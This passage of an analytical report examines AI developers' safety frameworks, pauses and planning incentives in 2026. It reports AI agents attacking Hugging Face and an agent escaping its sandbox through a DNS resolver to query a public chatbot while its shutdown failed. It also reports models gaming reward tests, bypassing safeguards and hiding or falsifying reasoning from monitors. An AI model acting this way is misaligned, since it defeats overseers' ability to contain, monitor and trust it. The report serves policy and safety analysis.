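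Outsiders also cannot check the forecast behind the declaration. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic could clear up much of the confusion with one paragraph stating whether it believes it has a clear lead and whether its rivals have strong safeguards. Its next risk report is due by February. The policy requires an outside review if that report covers a highly capable model and hides important evidence.

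On 30 November, twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. This was its most costly public step since the declaration, but it wasn't on the policy's list of planned measures for the research threshold.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI faced a more practical test, because its models were getting out. On 20 July 2026 it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, about a model designed for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that existing tests missed. OpenAI suspended access, used what it had learned to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. It presented the episode as further support for learning through gradual deployment. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), OpenAI discovered that same day that a swarm of its agents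 was attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Starting in late July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons. Fortune also reports that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing once a model reached the Critical level, as its Astra model seemed to have done.

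The framework seems to have played a smaller part in starting the pause than this implies. The pause had already begun when OpenAI determined, on 7 August, that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. The break-in probably prompted the first stop, and the framework then gave OpenAI a reason to keep some of the work on hold. In mid-August many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run had not started. Other Astra training went ahead because it met the new requirements.

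OpenAI also wrote new rules under which its monitoring would alert the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, a substantial amount for a company short of chips. Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

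The new rules had their first serious test a month later. On 20 September an OpenAI agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet. It still had access to a DNS resolver, the service that looks up a website's numerical address, and found that it could use this to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports. Under the August rule, staff should have paused it about two hours sooner.

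OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and said that it had stopped running its most capable models. It would resume training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and red-teaming the system further. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it was resuming frontier training in environments cut off from the internet. The pause therefore seems to have lasted about a month. Altman and Brockman later mentioned competitive harm, but its extent is hard to judge because they gave no figure in the post that Constantin describes.

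The red-teaming seems to have been a real test. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environments, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. In Millennium Challenge, by contrast, the controllers restricted what the opposing force could do. A remaining weakness is that OpenAI chose the attackers, judged the results and decided when training could resume.

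OpenAI had written down beforehand how to detect an escape and how quickly to react, but it seems to have settled the terms of the September pause only after the escape. The failed shutdown is the most useful lesson for planners because preventing it required no forecast of AI progress. An ordinary drill might have shown that the shutdown mechanism, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls a kill switch, didn't work.

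### Google DeepMind

There appears to be no public record of a comparable pause at Google DeepMind. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. Google DeepMind may have had less need to pause, or it may have delayed something without announcing it.

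Google DeepMind's record consists mostly of amendments, chiefly the gradual removal of its 2024 promise to pause development. The promise was never publicly tested, so outsiders cannot know whether the company found it unworkable or merely inconvenient. But the company also expanded its commitments in 2025, when it extended its safety cases to large-scale internal use.

### Models that may never be released

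In late November a new disagreement became public. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe the companies can safely release their most capable internal models, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and summarised in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026). Some want to keep such models for internal use only, and others think the companies should stop training new ones. Other insiders consider the problems fixable.

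The employees have two main technical worries. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating on the tests that reinforcement learning rewards them for passing, sometimes by bypassing their own safeguards. The second is that monitors have relied on reading the model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models now sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false explanation for whoever is checking. If they are right, a company could run every test its framework requires and still not know whether the model is safe.

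OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also argued that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe.

Anthropic is right about that. An unreleased model can't help a stranger build a weapon, but it can still sabotage the company's work, escape from a test or speed up the development of its successor. Withholding the model could speed up that development further if the company used the computing power saved by not serving customers for research. Outsiders would also lose the chance to find faults and prepare, which is the main benefit OpenAI claims for gradual release.

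The frameworks partly cover internal models. Anthropic, for example, must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. But its policy has no rule for choosing between releasing a model, using it only internally and shutting it down. Anthropic paused releases six days after the Axios report, but it still has to make the harder decision of what to do with the models it keeps.

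### Learning or retreat?

The companies generally defend changes to their policies as the result of learning, and Karnofsky makes this case best. He always saw Anthropic's first policy as a rough version that the company would improve, and he thinks people who treat it as sacred discourage companies from admitting mistakes. A fixed commitment helps if its writers predicted the future well, but otherwise it can keep safety staff on work that no longer matters or lead people to obey the letter of a rule they consider pointless.

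This is a reasonable defence of revision in general, but a company could use it to excuse any change. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted finishing its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It said frequent deadlines left teams too little time to improve their methods. That may well be true, but a company that just found the deadline inconvenient would have given the same reason.

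Three questions help to separate the two. Can the company name something it has found out since it wrote the rule? Would that finding justify the change even if the company had no rivals and the threshold were years away? Does the old rule still apply to the model that is close to the threshold, with the new rule applying only to later models? A company that is learning should usually be able to answer yes to all three, and some of its changes should make its rules harder to meet.

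| Change | What the company found out | Justified without rivals? | Old rule kept for the model at hand? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops requiring protection against insiders, May 2025 | Nothing new stated | Perhaps | No | Mostly retreat |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | Risk can stay unclear for many months | Only in part | Yes for Claude Opus 4.6, but not for later models | Some of each |
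| Anthropic redefines its research threshold, July 2026 | Its wording didn't settle whether steady progress counted | Yes | No | Probably learning, badly timed |
| OpenAI tightens monitoring and isolation, August 2026 | Its agents could escape from tests | Yes | The new rule was stricter | Learning |

OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their rules when they were close to a threshold, so the timing alone doesn't prove that either company was backing away from its plans. OpenAI's August changes left it with less computing power and delayed its research, but Anthropic's February changes let it avoid a possible pause, so they needed much stronger evidence to justify them.

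Part of that evidence has since weakened. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Within seven months OpenAI had paused twice without waiting for its rivals, and it remained one of the leading developers. Karnofsky could fairly reply that these pauses lasted weeks, not years, and that escaped agents prompted them more than a capability threshold did. The evidence in those cases was unusually clear, whereas he worried about long periods when nobody can show whether a model is dangerous. A company still needs a rule for those periods, though "pause for years" may have been a bad one.

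Anthropic can next show that it is learning on 15 January, when it has promised to release its framework on the speed of research. If the company sets a pace of research at which it will slow down, keeps that threshold for at least the next model, and lets METR decide when it has been reached, outsiders will be able to check whether the company follows its framework.

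## Which incentives keep long-range thinking thin?

A shortage of money won't explain anything missing from what Anthropic publishes on 15 January. According to Mowshowitz, the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. A planning team of twenty people, at a generous $1 million each per year, would cost it less than three hours' revenue.

Other explanations are more plausible. Competition may leave no time for planning, lawyers may discourage it, and a company that is selling shares may not want to publicize its worst fears. Developers may also keep good plans secret, expect AI to do the planning soon, or keep losing the people who do it. Some of these would reduce how much a company publishes but not how much it plans.

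### The next release

A new model brings in customers within weeks, while a crisis plan may go unused for years, and much of its benefit would go to people who aren't customers. If competition keeps long-range planning thin, we would expect developers to plan carefully where a plan can't slow them down and vaguely where it might. The safety frameworks fit this well. They are detailed about tests and safeguards, but Anthropic commits to the least in its policy when a careless rival is close behind, which is when waiting would most hurt its competitive position.

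Long-range planning takes little effort, but acting on a plan may lose a company market share. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's third-quarter growth, 45% in three months, "not good" and links it to a period when its models compared badly with rivals'. If two companies have equal revenue and one stays flat for a quarter while the other grows by 45%, the first company's share of their combined revenue falls from 50% to 41%. After a second such quarter, it is 32%. An executive who expects such losses has little reason to want a plan that will probably recommend waiting six months.

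The companies' own statements are consistent with this. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic favoured a slowdown only if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed for share offerings within the same fortnight. That looks hypocritical, but they would also behave this way if each sincerely wanted to wait and didn't trust the other to.

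OpenAI's 2018 charter, written when it was a non-profit with few rivals, committed it to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The commitment included a possible future, a signpost and a decision, and most later documents don't include all three. Not for Private Gain, an April 2025 open letter from legal experts and former OpenAI employees, noted that the company hadn't said whether the promise would survive its restructuring. Some leaders in the field now expect AGI within two or three years, but OpenAI has given no public sign that it is preparing to help Anthropic or Google DeepMind build it.

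Promises also become more expensive to keep as a company grows. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion when it first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Bloomberg put its value at $965 billion in June 2026, four months after Anthropic dropped the promise. A pause now puts about 240 times as much at risk. This is only a correlation, and Karnofsky gives other reasons for the change, but the money probably played a part.

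Competition can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and remained one of the leaders. Even without revenue, Anthropic has enough cash to cover nearly two years of computing obligations at the coming year's rate. Armed forces face more dangerous rivals than any company does, but this makes them plan more, because an enemy will look for the hole in a general's plan and attack through it. An AI company loses ground much more reliably by delaying than by preparing poorly. Google, for example, gains nothing in particular if OpenAI has no plan for a blackout.

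### Worst cases in court

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, 2026) relies heavily on the defendants' own words. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly, Google DeepMind's long safety paper, and a two-day-old amendment to Anthropic's prospectus. By 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze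 Frontier AI* (2026).

A cautious company lawyer might conclude that staff should write less down, because a scenario exercise describes in detail how the company's product could kill people, and American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. In negligence cases, judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, which is the same inequality planners use, (p − q) × L > C. Suppose an exercise finds that a $1 million shutdown drill would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The drill would prevent $10 million in expected harm, so if the company skips it and the accident happens, a plaintiff could use the company's own calculation to argue negligence.

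The same document would help a company that ran the drill. The plaintiffs in San Francisco, who are suing under an unfair business practices law rather than for negligence, also allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. A company that never wrote a plan will find that hard to answer. The legal danger is greatest for a company that plans but doesn't act on its plans.

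There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits has stopped any developer from planning. That doesn't prove much, since advice not to write something down leaves no public trace. But the companies' leaders still talk about extinction, and Anthropic mentioned it in a prospectus. Shell's history is also mildly reassuring. In 1998 its planners wrote a scenario in which violent storms hit the American east coast in 2010 and environmental groups then sued fossil-fuel companies for ignoring their own scientists. The document, which would be very useful to a plaintiff, later leaked, but Shell still publishes scenarios, with a careful legal notice attached. Lawyers probably affect how companies word their plans, and who gets to read them, more than whether they plan.

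### Selling shares

Companies about to sell shares to the public have reasons to sound normal. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company must balance their interests against a public purpose. Companies also have a legal reason to say less. American securities law protects many statements about the future if they carry suitable warnings, but the protection doesn't extend to a company's first public offering. A detailed public plan for 2028 would therefore be riskier for Anthropic this winter than for a company that has been listed for years.

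Investors have less power over Anthropic's decisions than this suggests. Anthropic's founders will jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will have the power to choose a majority of the board. New shareholders couldn't force haste by voting, even if all of them wanted it. They could sue, and *Not for Private Gain* warned that shareholders in a public benefit corporation can sue over neglected profits while the public can't sue over neglected safety. But when directors weigh profit against the public benefit, Delaware law largely protects them if their decisions are informed and free of conflicts of interest. A board that had worked through several scenarios before a costly pause could more easily show that it was informed.

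OpenAI has a stronger formal protection. Before Delaware's attorney general accepted its restructuring in October 2025, the company agreed that directors deciding safety and security questions would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI also postponed its share offering. It had filed confidentially in June 2026, but in September Altman said that, with everything happening on safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He told Shontell that he would have no problem defying investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). The delay may also have been good business, since it is hard to sell shares during a panic about extinction. But his promise to defy investors was not entirely empty,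 because two weeks after the interview OpenAI announced that it had stopped running its most capable models.

Share offerings are a poor explanation for thin long-range plans, because the plans were thin before anyone filed to go public. The Future of Life Institute gave an F for existential safety to both Meta, which has been listed since 2012, and Mistral, which is private.

Disclosure rules may even encourage long-range planning. In an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Goswami (2026), in *OpenAI will tell us when the world is ending*, describes OpenAI, and to some degree Anthropic, as in a difficult position because openness helps win over investors and the public. In September, OpenAI shared details of six episodes in which its models had misbehaved. But securities law mainly requires companies to disclose their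 risks. Since 2023, American regulators have also required listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. A similar rule for catastrophic AI risks would bring disclosure much closer to planning.

### Secrets from rivals

Secrecy is the easiest of these causes to observe because there is a record of it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating before it was published. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were so sensitive that METR had trouble even describing them.

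The same companies can be fairly open about other subjects. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions. The pilot's subject was potentially very embarrassing but would have been less useful to a competitor than the November study's, so if developers were hiding mainly embarrassing material, the pilot should have suffered more.

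Crisis plans are more like the subject of the pilot study than that of the November assessment. Knowing who at OpenAI has the authority to switch off a model doesn't help a rival build a better one. The need for secrecy is therefore a good explanation for why developers don't publish research forecasts, but a poor one for why they don't publish crisis plans, except for details that would help an attacker.

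Secrecy can make planning worse inside a company. Staff who can't show a scenario to outsiders get no review from the people most likely to notice a bad assumption, and developers can't learn from one another's near misses. Goswami cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the major break-in in July. If OpenAI had spotted and announced the earlier intrusion, other developers could have rehearsed for the later one.

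### Waiting for AI to do it

A company that expects AI to run its research by 2028 might sensibly leave some planning until then. Suppose a capable AI planner will be available in t months and needs w months to write a plan, people then need b months to put the plan into effect, and the company needs it working in d months. Waiting is safe only if

t + w + b ≤ d.

OpenAI hopes to have a true automated researcher in fifteen months. Suppose the company waits for that system to write its long-range plan, which takes a month, and needs the plan working 24 months from now. That leaves eight months to carry it out. A rule about who may stop a training run might take three months of approvals and drills, so it would be ready five months early. Security against a hostile state might take at least twelve months to build, so it would be at least four months late. Agreements with governments would probably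 take longer still, because writing the plan faster doesn't make diplomats trust each other sooner.

The companies clearly intend to rely on AI for technical safety work. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The evidence that the companies are also leaving strategy to AI is much weaker. No leader of a major developer seems to have said so in public, and the main sign is that the companies' plans become vague after the last capability threshold. That vagueness has other possible explanations, including honest ignorance.

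If developers are leaving long-range planning to future AI models, they may be relying on models they can't trust. Anthropic has warned investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A company that needs a plan for dealing with an untrustworthy model should not ask that model to write it. Older, better-understood models could already help, for example by listing every assumption behind Anthropic's policy, so the prospect of AI planners is a poor excuse for not having started.

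### Teams that didn't last

OpenAI has repeatedly set up groups to think ahead and then disbanded them. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, in May 2024, when its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. The company said it was spreading the work across its other teams. Leike complained that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models.

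OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world could handle very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready, and thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. He also said OpenAI reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to write about everything he considered important. OpenAI's mission alignment team, formed in September 2024 and led by Joshua Achiam, no longer existed by early 2026.

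These losses matter because much of a planning team's value comes from what its members remember. Andrew Marshall had more than forty years to learn which of his office's judgements had been wrong. A group that lasts about a year will be gone before it can check most of its forecasts. Its successor may repeat the same work, and managers learn that they can outlast the planners.

The loss of teams partly results from the other causes. Leike's team was short of computing power before he resigned, so it was already losing a contest for resources. But OpenAI has hired Dean Ball to run its new strategic futures team, so someone there evidently still wants the work done. Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to use its resignations to explain Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's plans.

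### Why Shell and the armed forces had more time

Condon (2025) notes in *Corporate Scenarios* that by the end of the 1970s most of the largest American and multinational corporations used scenarios, especially companies with expensive assets and long horizons, such as those in oil and mining. A manager who builds a refinery has to care about the next fifteen years. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers, which first flew in 1952, and expects to keep them into the 2050s. Anthropic went through at least three versions of its Claude Opus model between February and October 2026, so a plan for one of those versions may be out of date before the planners agree on it.

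The armed forces also have permanent staffs whose careers depend partly on planning. War colleges teach it, officers rotate through planning posts, and Congress requires the Pentagon to produce a defence strategy every four years. The Soviet Union needed years to respond to a new American bomber, which gave Marshall's analysts time to study how it might respond, whereas an AI company may have to respond to a competitor's release within weeks.

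Anthropic provides the best evidence that the life of an asset affects how far ahead a company plans. Its computing contracts run as late as 2045, while its published safety plans extend about one model ahead. Its leaders face the same competitive pressure in both cases, but they take a long view when a supplier demands a long contract.

Shell and the Pentagon had long-lived assets and gave planners time to work, but this didn't guarantee that anyone would listen, and planners still needed a powerful protector. Shell nearly closed its scenario team at least three times. In 2011, to save money, the Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command, which had run the Millennium Challenge war game and published studies of future warfare. In 2025 it ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall used to lead.

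### What the law requires

Laws could make someone responsible for long-range planning at companies where nobody protects it now. Several existing laws cover some planning, but they focus on dangerous models and don't address most of a company's strategy.

| | Status in December 2026 | Main planning duty |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | Published in July 2025; a voluntary way to meet binding duties that the European Commission can enforce from August 2026 | Write scenarios for each systemic risk; estimate when models will reach the next risk tier |
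| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; review it every year |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's |
| **Three federal bills** | Not law | Mainly testing of models by a new regulator |

The European code comes closest to requiring foresight. Developers that sign its safety chapter must work out how a model could lead to a large-scale harm, such as a biological attack or a loss of control, and use those scenarios when they estimate the risk. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and give their assumptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. But the code's scenarios describe what a model might do, so a developer could comply fully without considering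 a price war, a nationalisation or a rival that ignores the rules.

SB 53 applies in full to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year. Their frameworks must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, responses to serious incidents, and the risks of using models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These deadlines give a company a good reason to decide beforehand who will investigate an incident and who will report it to the state.

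California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the framework it wrote for itself. That is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the fine won't deter much, and it gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The law probably didn't cause that change, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, but regulators should expect some companies to weaken their commitments to avoid fines. A minimum standard would help because a company couldn't avoid it by writing a weaker policy.

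The New York law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and create an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Congress might have overridden both state laws. In June 2026, a draft from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed setting aside state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three main federal proposals now does so, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

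All three proposals would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, by which time OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. The White House is moving faster, and its SI Force, which deals with frontier developers, has given them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors may look only at models, they will not test a company's assumptions about its rivals and its finances.

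Companies also help decide how strict these duties will be. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and suggested it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Amodei's outline in November was considerably stricter than the draft. It is too early to tell which version Anthropic will lobby for.

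A legal duty to write scenarios has had mixed results at banks. Condon recounts that investors first promoted climate scenarios as a voluntary tool, before financial regulators around the world made them a standard requirement. Large banks set up teams to design them, but critics later found that the most widely used scenarios grossly underestimated the damage from climate change. Condon argues that who writes the scenarios matters a great deal. Regulators can also withdraw such rules, as American bank regulators did with their guidance on climate risk in 2025. A law can reliably get an AI developer to set up a scenario team, but a developer that writes its own scenarios will be tempted to choose ones in which it survives.

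### Pressure from staff and investors

Employees have the best record of changing a developer's plans quickly. OpenAI's staff stopped the "countries plan" by threatening to quit, and the staff letter of July 2026 put pacing on the industry's agenda. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe another dispute, in which OpenAI employees made Greg Brockman yield. Executives have good reason to listen because a company's best researchers are harder to replace than its chips.

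Staff pressure is much better at blocking plans than at producing them, because employees can't object to a plan that nobody has written. Their incentives are also mixed, since many own shares that would lose value in a long pause. At Anthropic, employees will also have some formal power. In Mowshowitz's reading, they and the founders could together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could either protect a cautious plan or remove one.

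Investors have done less so far. They could ask a developer to show how long it can wait for its safeguards and still pay its suppliers, a safety question that bond analysts are well qualified to answer. In other industries, insurers often enforce safety by refusing to cover a factory without proper fire precautions. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, which suggests that insurers won't play this role for AI, at least for the largest risks.

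### Which causes matter most

The table ranks the six causes by the strength of the public evidence that each keeps planning thin. A low rank may only mean that a cause is hard to observe.

| Cause | Strength of evidence | If competition eased |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | Strong for weak promises to wait; moderate for missing crisis plans | Would shrink |
| **Secrecy** | Strong for missing publications; weak for missing plans | Would shrink, except where attackers could benefit |
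| **Loss of teams** | Moderate, and almost all from OpenAI | Would partly remain |
| **Belief that AI will do the planning** | Moderate for technical safety; weak for strategy | Would mostly remain |
| **Share offerings** | Weak and mixed | Would partly remain |
| **Fear of lawsuits** | Weak; plausible but almost invisible | Would remain |

Competition ranks first among the incentives that discourage long-range thinking because the companies cite it, their policies contain exceptions for it, and their promises are weakest where keeping them would most hurt their ability to compete. Secrecy is equally well documented but explains less of the problem. Fear of lawsuits would rank higher if a court case uncovered instructions not to write scenarios down.

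Under an enforceable agreement to slow down, a company would lose much less by following a plan that required it to wait. The agreement would also give planners more time and reduce the need to hide research from rivals. By itself, it wouldn't give outsiders a right to see companies' crisis plans or make executives read them. In the 1980s, Shell had slower rivals than AI developers do, assets that lasted for decades and a famous scenario team, but its top managers largely ignored the scenarios.
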